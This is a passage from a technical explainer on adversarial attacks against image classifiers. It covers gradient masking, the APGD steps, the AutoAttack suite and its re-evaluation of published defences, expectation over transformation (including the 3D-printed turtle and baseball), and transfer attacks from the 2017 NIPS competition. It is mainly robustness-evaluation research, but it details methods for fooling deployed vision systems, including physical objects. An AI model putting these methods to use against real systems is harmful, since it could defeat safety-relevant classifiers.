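A saturated softmax is one case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial images. Perhaps the simplest case is a defence that rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But a change that moves enough pixel values across the rounding thresholds can still fool the classifier.

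Gradient masking can also come from discontinuous outputs, randomness inside the network, or a loss surface with many small peaks, as with logit pairing. Defenders can cause it unintentionally, and training that rewards very large logits may be enough.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so the layer's output jumps whenever the set of k largest changes. Its CIFAR-10 network classified 79.28% of clean images correctly. In Croce and Hein's tests, the better of two gradient-based APGD attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.34%, while random search, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. RobustBench now lists its robust accuracy as 7.40%, after one further run of APGD and thirty of random search.

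The order of those results is a standard warning sign. An attacker who knows the gradients should do at least as well as one who sees only the scores, so if the score-based attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Another sign is an attack that stops improving with more steps.

An attack can pass these checks and still miss adversarial images. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, applied the checks to a CIFAR-10 network built from simulated oscillators with random initial states. Accuracy was 81.81% under random search and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. Lengthening PGD from 10 steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 79.80% to 76.10%. Both results are what a working attack should produce. But images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, with no knowledge of the target, lowered accuracy to 70.59%, so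 the attack with full knowledge must have missed some adversarial images. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

### APGD step by step

APGD deals with the fixed step. It accepts any of the losses above and proceeds as follows under an L∞ budget:

1. Choose the number of iterations and start with a step size η of 2ε, the full width of a pixel value's allowed range.
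2. From the current point x, take a sign step of size η and project, which gives a trial point v.
3. Add momentum: move to x + 0.75 · (v − x) + 0.25 · (x − x′), where x′ is the previous point, and project again.
4. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η.
6. After halving, go back to the best point and continue from there.

The momentum term shrinks steps that reverse direction. Suppose a pixel value has just moved up by 0.04 and the gradient now points down. Plain PGD would move it by −0.04, but with momentum the move is 0.75 × (−0.04) + 0.25 × 0.04 = −0.02, half as far. If the gradient still pointed up, the move would be the full 0.04.

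In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The periods between them are long at first, so the attack can cross the permitted region in large steps, and get shorter so that the step size can shrink quickly once the attack is refining a good point. Seven halvings reduce the step size from 2ε to ε/64.

APGD halves the step at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last one raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved there. The second test catches cycles. A loop of four points with three small rises and one large fall has a success rate of exactly 75%, so the attack could repeat it indefinitely without failing the first test. Requiring that the step was not halved at the last checkpoint gives each new step size a full period to improve the best loss.

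Croce and Hein fix all these numbers in advance, including the momentum weight, so the tester chooses only how many iterations to run. A longer run keeps the step size large for more iterations. In their tests, this made the loss rise more slowly at first but end higher.

The two-pixel example, with momentum left out, shows how halving and restarting work together. The attack takes the four steps of 0.04 already described, then reaches a checkpoint. Only two of the four steps raised the loss, so the attack halves its step to 0.02 and returns to its best point, (0.04, 0.10), where the loss is 0.095. The next step overshoots the ridge at d1 = 0.03 and lands equally far on the other side, at (0.02, 0.10), where the loss is again 0.095. The step after that goes back to (0.04, 0.10). Neither step raises the loss, so at the next checkpoint the attack halves its step to 0.01 and restarts from (0.04,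 0.10). One step then reaches the maximum at (0.03, 0.10), where the loss is 0.1. The attack stays there because the slope in d1 is zero and d2 is at the edge of the box.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss, and 35 with DLR. When it lost, it was mostly because gradient masking made the extreme fixed step of 2ε the best choice.

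The average gain was small, however. With cross-entropy, the most reliable version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD left 54.00%. Changing APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%. So the loss mattered more than the step rule, although much of that difference comes from a few networks on which cross-entropy fails almost completely. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy worked slightly better, leaving 44.75% accuracy against 46.03% for untargeted DLR.

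### The four attacks in AutoAttack

No single loss or search method did best everywhere, so Croce and Hein assembled four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy**, for 100 iterations. This is the loss that most evaluations use, and it gave the best results on randomised defences.
- **APGD with targeted DLR**, for 100 iterations against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. It withstands rescaled logits, and the nine targets give nine different directions of search. On CIFAR and ImageNet it beat untargeted DLR with five restarts on 35 of 36 networks, once by 12.48 points.
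- **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary), also against nine classes. Instead of maximising a loss within the budget, it looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target by a flat surface and moves towards it. FAB uses gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax does not stop it.
- **Square Attack**, with 5,000 queries. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, judging only by the scores. There is no gradient for the defence to mask.

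The untargeted form of FAB needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much computation on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Fixing the number of target classes keeps the amount of computation independent of the total number of classes.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The following robust accuracies, all in per cent, come from Croce and Hein's tests at L∞ budgets of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST:

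| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

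On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, a single APGD attack would have given almost the same robust accuracy as the full AutoAttack suite. On k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples. On the bilaterally trained network, the combined attacks fooled the network on more images than any single attack did, because they succeeded on partly different images.

Targeted DLR was the most dependable component. Robust accuracy under targeted DLR was never more than 12 points higher than under the best attack on the same network. For cross-entropy, the gap was 89 points on one CIFAR-10 defence, which had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under cross-entropy and 0% under targeted DLR.

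### What became of the published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the 49 deterministic networks, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The other deterministic network scored 0.03 points higher than reported. Its designers had tested it using a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

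Robust accuracy fell by very different amounts across defences. Most adversarially trained networks lost only a few points, and the network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.00. Several newer defences with higher reported accuracy ended up below that network. Adversarial training was therefore the approach that still worked after the re-evaluation, and the improvements that held up came mostly from refining it or adding training data.

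Croce and Hein modified the suite for randomised defences. APGD averaged 20 gradients at each point, a simple form of expectation over transformation (EOT). Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. In all nine evaluations, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure. The gap exceeded 10 points in seven of them, and the largest was 37.7 points.

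These results support using AutoAttack as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein describe it. A defence that passes may still be unsafe, because a designer who knows the four attacks can build, even unintentionally, something that stops only those four.

### Mixing losses within one run

AutoAttack uses a separate run for each loss. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) instead switch losses partway through a single run, so each stage starts where the last one stopped.

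They illustrate the idea with a linear classifier of three classes and two inputs. The margin loss targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. Here that is class 2, although the boundary with class 3 is nearer, and the attack gets stuck at the edge of the ball without ever turning towards class 3. With cross-entropy, which takes both wrong classes into account, the attack crosses the decision boundary. The printed L2 budget of 0.4 is too small for any attack to succeed, because the nearer boundary lies 0.50 from the image. With a budget of 0.6, the example works as described.

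The alternating attack was run on 25 defended networks, taking 100 plain sign steps of ε/4 from the clean image. Cross-entropy followed by DLR beat either loss alone every time. On average, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.39 percentage points more than the better single loss on CIFAR-10, and by 2.29 more on ImageNet. The margin loss followed by DLR gained nothing, presumably because the two losses are so similar. Adding a third stage made little difference.

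With three stages, the alternating attack also beat the untargeted versions of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks on each of 15 CIFAR-10 networks, outperforming the strongest by 0.42 points on average. But AutoAttack uses targeted versions of two of them. On one ResNet-50, the alternating attack left 50.27% accuracy, while the full AutoAttack suite left 49.25%. Switching losses improves a single run with little extra compute, but it recovers only part of the gain from targeting nine classes.

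In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity closed most of this gap with a hybrid APGD, described in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. The simplest version uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient, before the main loop, and untargeted DLR after that. A refined version, A+, first takes a few steps that push each image away from whichever class currently ranks tenth, then switches to ordinary DLR once the choice of class stabilizes.

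On a CIFAR-10 network, standard untargeted DLR left 68.23% accuracy after 276 seconds. In the same time, the simple hybrid left 67.67% and A+ left 67.44%. Targeted APGD left 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Across all twelve settings, A+ came within 0.18 points of targeted APGD except on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the gap was 0.70. In the eight settings where each untargeted attack had a single run, A+ took between a fifth and an eighth of the time targeted APGD needed. Reversing the simple hybrid's order, with DLR first and cross-entropy in the main loop, gave consistently worse results.

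The choice of the tenth class looks arbitrary, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity say it deserves further study. They tested only networks trained with ordinary adversarial training or close variants, so it is still unclear whether a single hybrid run would match nine targeted runs on a defence that masks its gradients.

### How much of AutoAttack is necessary?

The suite is expensive, and in 2025 Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, measured what each part contributes. They switched attacks, random starts and EOT on and off for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks. Three of the networks were adversarially trained, and the fourth relied on masked gradients. For one of the trained networks and for the masked one, with neither random starts nor EOT, the shares of images misclassified at 8/255 were:

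| Attacks run in sequence | Trained network | Passes per image | Masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| … plus APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| … plus FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| … plus Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

The pass counts include both forward and backward passes and are for the trained network. More than three quarters of those passes did not raise the misclassified share, and results were similar on the other two trained networks. Square Attack belongs in the suite because it raised the misclassified share on the masked network by almost 11 points. The case for FAB is weaker, since it added nothing on either network in the table, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves it out of its AutoAttack runs as ineffective.

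Random starts and EOT usually changed the results on the trained networks by 0.1 points or less. For random starts, this agrees with the small effect of restarts on recent defended networks. The EOT result is less informative because all four networks are deterministic, so repeated passes return the same gradient and averaging them has no effect.

A tester with a conventional adversarially trained network could therefore stop after the two APGD attacks and get nearly the same robustness estimate. But testers don't know in advance whether a new defence is conventional, and the last attack in the sequence is the most likely to reveal that it isn't.

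### The leaderboard

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised networks and require that a defence have generally non-zero gradients and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many of the defences that would mask gradients. The leaderboard also includes results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, and ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

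The top model in RobustBench's table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is WideResNet-94-16, a very large network from a 2024 study of how adversarial training scales. It was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its accuracy is 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the attacks cause errors on about a fifth of the test set, beyond the images it already gets wrong. In the same table, Mądry and colleagues' approach has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

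If entries were ranked by AutoAttack alone, first place would go to a different network, the one that tops Bunzel's survey with 75.28% robust accuracy. That network uses MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. An adapted APGD lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

The same thing happens on ImageNet at 4/255. Using AutoAttack alone, Bunzel finds that a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large transformer, ranks first with 62.12% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list it at 58.92%, behind the leader, another Swin-L trained with the MIMIR method, which has 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy.

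For networks without such additions, later attacks have found little that AutoAttack missed. MALT, a 2024 attack, lowered the top-ranked network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench. When Bunzel surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, however, its newest network still dated from 2024.

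## How does an attack take its gradient over many augmented copies of an image?

PGD and APGD compute each gradient at a single point, the current adversarial image. This suits attacks in which the same network will classify that exact image. The image may fail to fool the classifier if it is first shifted by a few pixels or if the classifier is a different network. An augmentation-aware attack accounts for such differences by stepping in the direction that raises the average loss over transformed copies of the image.

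### The average loss

Let T be a transformation drawn at random from some distribution, such as a shift of up to ten pixels in any direction. The attacker's problem becomes:

maximise over δ the average over T of L(θ, T(x + δ), y), with the same limits on δ as before.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) called this approach expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker adds δ before the transformation T, so a single δ has to work for as many versions of T as possible.

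The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling transformations T and averaging their gradients. For each sampled T, the network's gradient g has one number per pixel value of the transformed copy, and the chain rule converts g into a gradient for the original image. Shifts, crops, rotations and resizes are all linear, meaning that T(x) = Ax + b for some matrix A and vector b, so the gradient with respect to δ is Aᵀg. If T shifts the image three pixels to the right, Aᵀ shifts the gradient three pixels to the left. If T averages two neighbouring pixels into one, each neighbour receives half of that pixel's gradient. Pixels that T crops away receive a gradient of zero.

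One PGD step with n sampled transformations looks like this:

```
total ← 0
repeat n times:
    draw a transformation T
    u ← T(x + δ)
    g ← gradient of L(θ, u, y) with respect to u
    total ← total + g carried back through T
δ ← δ + α · sign(total / n)
δ ← clip δ to between −ε and ε
δ ← clip(x + δ to between 0 and 1) − x
```

The limits apply to x + δ, not to the copies, which the attacker discards after each step. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library, offers much the same procedure for networks that are themselves random. It attributes the procedure to a 2019 proposal called "averaged PGD", whose abbreviation, APGD, does not refer to Auto-PGD here.

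### Swapping two pixels

Suppose a surrogate's loss gradient on a two-pixel image is (3, −1) everywhere, so changing the pixels by d1 and d2 changes the loss by 3d1 − d2. T swaps the two pixels half the time and leaves the image unchanged the other half.

Plain PGD takes the step (ε, −ε), which raises the loss on the original by 3ε + ε = 4ε. On the swapped copy, the network receives the same changes in the opposite order, (−ε, ε), and the loss falls by 4ε.

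The averaged attack also computes a gradient on the swapped copy. This is again (3, −1), but its first entry now belongs to the original's second pixel, so carrying it back through the swap gives (−1, 3). The average of (3, −1) and (−1, 3) is (1, 1), and the attack steps to (ε, ε):

| Step | Change in loss, original | Change in loss, swapped copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, −ε) | +4ε | −4ε | 0 |
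| (ε, ε) | +2ε | +2ε | +2ε |

The averaged step gains half as much on the original image as the plain step does, but it also gains on the augmented copy. An attacker who didn't map the second gradient back through the augmentation would average (3, −1) with itself and take the plain step.

### How many copies?

If the gradient on one random copy has variance V, the average over n independent copies has variance V/n. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many copies. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so an attack with 20 copies per step takes as much compute as 20 runs of ordinary PGD.

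When an attack steps by the sign of the gradient, noise changes the step only if it flips the sign of a component. In the swap example, a single random copy gives either (3, −1) or (−1, 3), so one sign is always wrong. Averaging over five copies gives a wrong sign 37.5% of the time, and averaging over ten does so 11% of the time.

The option that takes the least computation per step is to draw one new augmented copy each time and let the steps average out the noise. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) treat the attack as stochastic optimisation and cite a bound for smooth, convex problems. After K steps, the error is of order 1/K + σ/√K, where σ² bounds the variance of each gradient estimate. Averaging n copies per step divides σ by √n, so the second term depends only on the total number of copies, nK, while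 the first term shrinks with more steps. One copy per step therefore looks best for a fixed amount of computation.

But the bound assumes a convex loss and steps along the gradient itself. A deep network's loss is not convex, and sign steps on single copies can cancel out. In the swap example, the steps are (+, −) and (−, +) with equal probability, so the average change in δ is zero. Momentum helps because a running sum of the two gradients is (2, 2), which has the right signs.

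A few copies per step often help. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that using five copies instead of one substantially improved a transfer attack whose surrogate includes a randomised denoiser, while using ten added little further improvement and took much longer. Five were too few in *DRIFT* (2025), which tested a randomised defence against PGD with 5, 10 and 20 copies. Going from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 alone lowered it by 6.34 points at 8/255. A tester should therefore add copies until robust accuracy stops falling.

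The running time also depends on whether the software processes the copies in parallel. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tested their transfer attack with a small convolutional network as the surrogate. As the number of copies per step increased from 10 to 101, the success rate against a vision transformer rose from 63.0% to 76.1%, and the time per image rose from 0.21 to 1.85 seconds. Peak memory rose from 2.2 to 5.7 gigabytes because the program processes the copies in parallel. Another attack in the same comparison, which processes them largely one after another, used less than 1.9 gigabytes but took 39.5 seconds per image with 101 copies.

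Averaging over more copies reduces sampling noise, but the average does not converge to the gradient of the original image. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, averaged gradients over 20 randomly resized and padded copies. On six ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, the difference between this average and the original image's gradient was, on average, nearly as long as the original gradient. Some of that difference is remaining sampling noise, but much of it comes from the choice of T. The averaged gradient was less noisy than a single gradient of the original image on all six networks. It was noisier on eight of nine adversarially trained networks, because their gradients vary so little that the random resizing added more noise than the averaging removed.

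### Which transformations are usable?

T has to preserve the image's label. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so the loss for "6" is high whatever the attacker does, and the gradient on that copy is of little use. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of a T that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no perturbation can survive. Even when T preserves the label, a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

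The attacker also needs the derivative of T with respect to the pixels. Random choices, such as the angle or crop position, don't interfere with this, because the attacker draws them first and holds them fixed while computing the gradient. Rounding, as in JPEG compression, is a problem because its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real transformation on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If T changes the image only slightly, the approximation can be the identity function, which passes the gradient back unchanged. The identity would be a bad choice for the pixel swap because it doesn't carry the gradient back through the swap.

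A poor approximation of the gradient can make an attack much weaker. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a defence that applies random differentiable transformations, using the same averaged PGD with three different backward passes. The defence was 26.06% accurate against exact derivatives and 41.25% accurate against the identity. Small networks trained to imitate each transformation gave the weakest attack, leaving the defence 65.28% accurate. One reason is that each output pixel of these networks depends only on inputs fewer than 11 pixels away, so they cannot imitate a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further.

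### The turtle and the baseball

EOT began as a way to make adversarial objects that work in the physical world. Earlier adversarial images could still fool a classifier when printed and photographed from straight ahead, but they often failed when the angle changed. Athalye and colleagues wanted the classifier to output a chosen wrong label from many viewpoints, so they maximised the average log-probability of that label over random transformations. They subtracted a penalty for visible change, measured in a colour space modelled on human vision, instead of setting a fixed budget ε.

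The first test used 1,000 flat images from ImageNet, a random target label for each, and the Inception v3 classifier. The transformations rescaled each image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, shifted it, changed its brightness and added noise. Over 1,000 new transformations of each adversarial image, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 70.0% on the transformed originals and 0.9% on the transformed adversarial images.

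For solid objects, the attacker controls the texture (the colours on the surface), and T is the process of rendering the object from a random position. For a fixed pose, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. This is again the form Ax + b, so the gradient can pass from the picture back to the texture. Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over 40 poses at each step, reusing up to 32 from the previous step because computing new ones took a lot of computation.

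They made 200 adversarial textures, one for each of 20 target labels on each of ten 3D models. In simulation, the classifier gave the target label for 83.4% of random poses on average, though the rate was far lower for some textures. The average distortion per pixel was about a hundred times larger than for the flat images.

Finally, they had two objects 3D-printed in colour, after adding camera noise, lighting changes and printing errors to the transformations. They took 100 photographs of each while walking around it:

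| Object | Target label | Classified as the target | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. Two objects are too few to estimate how often the method works on a new one, and the photographs were not a random sample of viewpoints. The results do show that a rough model of lighting, cameras and printers was good enough for the attack to work on real photographs.

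### Known randomness and unknown networks

When a defence transforms images at random, it determines the distribution T. An attacker who knows the defence can sample from T, and using more copies gives a better estimate of the average gradient over T. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends averaging the gradient over n queries within each step, rather than running n attacks on noisy gradients and averaging their results.

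Even with the right T, the average loss may be the wrong objective. Suppose a two-class defence averages its probabilities over three random copies. One perturbation gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, and another gives it 0.3 on all three copies. The average loss is 3.14 for the first and 1.20 for the second, so EOT selects the first. But the defence still classifies the image correctly under the first perturbation, because the correct class has an average probability of 0.60. The second perturbation lowers that average to 0.30, and the defence misclassifies the image. Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the logits over the copies and compute one loss from the average. This worked better against their defence, and they attribute the improvement to less noisy gradients.

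In a transfer attack, the attacker averages over copies to make the perturbation depend less on quirks of the surrogate, whether or not the victim transforms the image. Liu and colleagues explain this as an implicit ensemble, in which each transformation followed by the surrogate acts as a slightly different network, so the attack has to fool many networks at once. These networks all share one set of weights, so they may also share weaknesses that the victim lacks. The attacker must also choose T without a defence to match. Sampling more copies gives a more accurate average over the chosen transformations, but only tests on other networks can show whether the choice was good.

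Some attacks fall between the two uses. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) generates images at a fixed size, such as 256 by 256 pixels, while many classifiers take 224 by 224. The attacker doesn't know which preprocessing steps the victim classifier uses, so the attack averages over random resizes, interpolation methods and near-central crops to make the images work under a range of them.

Averaging can also smooth a jagged loss when neither the classifier nor its preprocessing is random. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a software tutorial, attacks a k-winners-take-all network by averaging gradient estimates from 300 random points near the image at every step. The attack fooled the network on four of five test images, compared with two for plain PGD. Five images are too few to measure the gain, and 100 steps require 30,000 gradient estimates per image.

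### Augmentation in training

Ordinary data augmentation uses the same kinds of transformation to adjust the network's weights rather than the image. Training on shifted or cropped images with their original labels teaches the network to ignore such changes.

*Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds the transformations to the inner maximisation of adversarial training. The attack searches for a single perturbation δ that maximises the sum of the loss L(θ, T(x + δ), y) over the transformations T.

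They used a fixed set of crops, nine for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10, so there was no sampling noise. At test time, the classifier averaged its outputs over the same crops. Compared with standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 93.2% to 95.7% on MNIST and from 49.7% to 54.4% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 attack used only seven steps, and the new network's accuracy fell to 50.3% with 20 steps.

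To test whether the shared perturbation mattered, Yao and colleagues trained an MNIST network on crops that they had attacked separately, and still averaged its outputs over the crops at test time. Its accuracy under attack was 93.4%, almost the same as with standard adversarial training, so the gain did not come from cropping or from averaging the outputs alone. They suspect that separate attacks pull the weights in contradictory directions. The crops also had to be large enough. With 12-by-12 crops of the 28-by-28 digits, accuracy on clean images was 11.3%, close to guessing.

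Sitawarin and colleagues tried something similar with random transformations, training their defence on images from a 50-step version of their own attack. Robust accuracy rose from 29.91% to 41.30% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.34% to 8.68% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Standard adversarial training, without random transformations, reached 45.30% and 37.10%. Sitawarin and colleagues blame the weakness of the training attack, since their full attack needs more than 1,000 steps before its results level off, which was impractical for training.

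## How did the 2017 competition attacks target ensembles of defended networks?

In 2017, Google Brain organised a contest for the NIPS machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attack programs and defended classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The two best untargeted attacks each computed gradients on seven or eight surrogates. The winner, Tsinghua University's TSAIL team, added momentum to I-FGSM. Sangxia Huang, who finished half a percentage point behind, averaged the gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image.

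### The rules

Kurakin and colleagues count 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round. The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs that fit ImageNet's categories and kept them secret, but gave the teams another 1,000 for practice. For each batch of 100 images, they chose the perturbation budget ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, passed it to the attack program, and clipped the program's output to that budget. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image, so attackers had to divide that time among extra steps, surrogates and augmented copies.

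The contest allowed only transfer attacks, but attackers could still guess what many of the defences contained, because most of the top ones were built on a published network whose weights anyone could download.

An attack's average score is the share of all pairs of defence and image in which the defence mislabels the image. Its worst-case score is its success rate against the defence that resisted it best. An attack that always fools 90 of 105 defences and never fools the other 15 has an average score of 0.857 and a worst-case score of zero. Defences are likewise scored on their average accuracy over all attacks and their accuracy against the most damaging one. The competition ranked attacks and defences by their average scores only.

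The organisers left out any program that failed on some of its inputs. The published point totals imply that 105 defences and 145 attacks remained.

### What the attacks were up against

Several of the defended networks came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which was motivated by a flaw in single-step adversarial training. A network trained this way can lower its loss without becoming robust, by curving its loss surface near each training image so that a single gradient step no longer produces an effective attack.

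Adversarial training made single-step attacks on an Inception v3 weaker relative to iterative ones. A single step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of single-step images computed from its own gradients and 36.3% of those computed from an undefended Inception v4, so the single-step attack worked better without access to the trained network's weights.

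Ensemble adversarial training computes some of the training attacks on other networks, whose weights stay fixed, so changes to the loss surface of the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks. This lowered the highest error under attacks from unseen networks from 40.8% to about 34% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception-ResNet v2, a larger network, which then had an error of 20.2% on clean images. The networks remained vulnerable to iterative white-box attacks.

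The Inception-ResNet version won the contest's first development round with a score of 95.3%, and Tramèr and colleagues then published it. The organisers used it as their baseline defence in the final round, where its accuracy was 77.3% on average and 1.9% in the worst case. By then attackers could compute its gradients directly, and both leading teams used it as a surrogate.

TSAIL won the defence track with a denoiser, a network that predicts the perturbation so that the defence can subtract it. The team trained it on 20,000 ImageNet photographs attacked by FGSM and I-FGSM on many networks. Their high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) learns to reproduce a classifier's activations on the clean image, either at its last convolutional layer or at its logits, whereas a conventional denoiser learns to reproduce the image's pixels. Leftover noise that would change the label therefore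 increases the training loss more than noise the classifier ignores.

HGD averaged 95.3% accuracy, but one attack reduced it to 11.8%. The 24th-ranked team had the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%. It randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the network that Tramèr and colleagues had published.

### The winning attack

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe TSAIL's attack, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It keeps a running total m of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

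m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁

δ ← δ + (ε/K) · sign(m)

Here K is the number of steps and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. TSAIL used K = 10 and μ = 1, so every past gradient counts equally. K steps of size ε/K can change a pixel value by at most ε, so projection onto the L∞ ball is unnecessary.

Dividing by ‖g‖₁ matters because gradients vary greatly in size during a run. Suppose the first gradient is (0.009, 0.001) and the second is (−0.3, 0.2). Their plain sum is (−0.291, 0.201), so the first gradient has almost no influence. After normalisation they are (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.6, 0.4), and their sum is (0.3, 0.5), so the attack keeps raising the first pixel value.

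Momentum addresses a weakness of I-FGSM in transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 at ε = 16/255 and tried the images on Inception v4:

| Attack | Success on Inception v3 (surrogate) | Success on Inception v4 (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate more often than FGSM does, but it is less successful on the victim, and its success there falls as the number of steps grows. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, with the surrogate as the training data and the victim as the test data. In their account, I-FGSM climbs to a peak in the loss that exists only on the surrogate, while momentum carries the attack past such peaks. They also offer the simpler explanation that momentum keeps the steps pointing in similar directions, which gives the final perturbation a larger L2 norm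 and may improve transfer whatever peak the attack reaches.

With momentum and Inception v3 as the only surrogate, adversarial images fooled the three networks from ensemble adversarial training only 7.8% to 15.2% of the time. With six surrogates, some of them defended, the rates rose to 23.3% to 40.3%, roughly double those of I-FGSM with the same surrogates.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

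Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea of attacking several surrogates at once in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. On 100 ImageNet photographs, targeted images made on one network produced the target label on another at most 4% of the time. Targeted images made on four surrogates produced it on a fifth network 11% to 46% of the time. When the images were untargeted, the fifth network's accuracy was at most 6%.

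The root-mean-square size of these perturbations was about 17 brightness levels for the untargeted images and 30 for the targeted ones, both more than the 16 possible under the contest's largest perturbation limit.

Liu and colleagues also found that different networks' gradients for the same image are nearly perpendicular, so to first order, a step along one network's gradient does little to raise another's loss. But the networks' boundaries around the correct class lined up well in the two-dimensional slice they plotted, which may be why larger perturbations transfer.

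Attacking more surrogate networks at once doesn't always make the attack more effective. Tramèr and colleagues attacked three undefended networks together and found that the resulting images were no more effective against their defended networks than images made by attacking each of the three separately.

An attacker with several surrogates must decide what to average. With weights w(k) that add up to 1, and with z_k and p_k as the logits and probabilities of surrogate k, the loss can take three forms:

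- **averaged losses:** −Σ w(k) · log p_k(y)
- **averaged probabilities:** −log(Σ w(k) · p_k(y))
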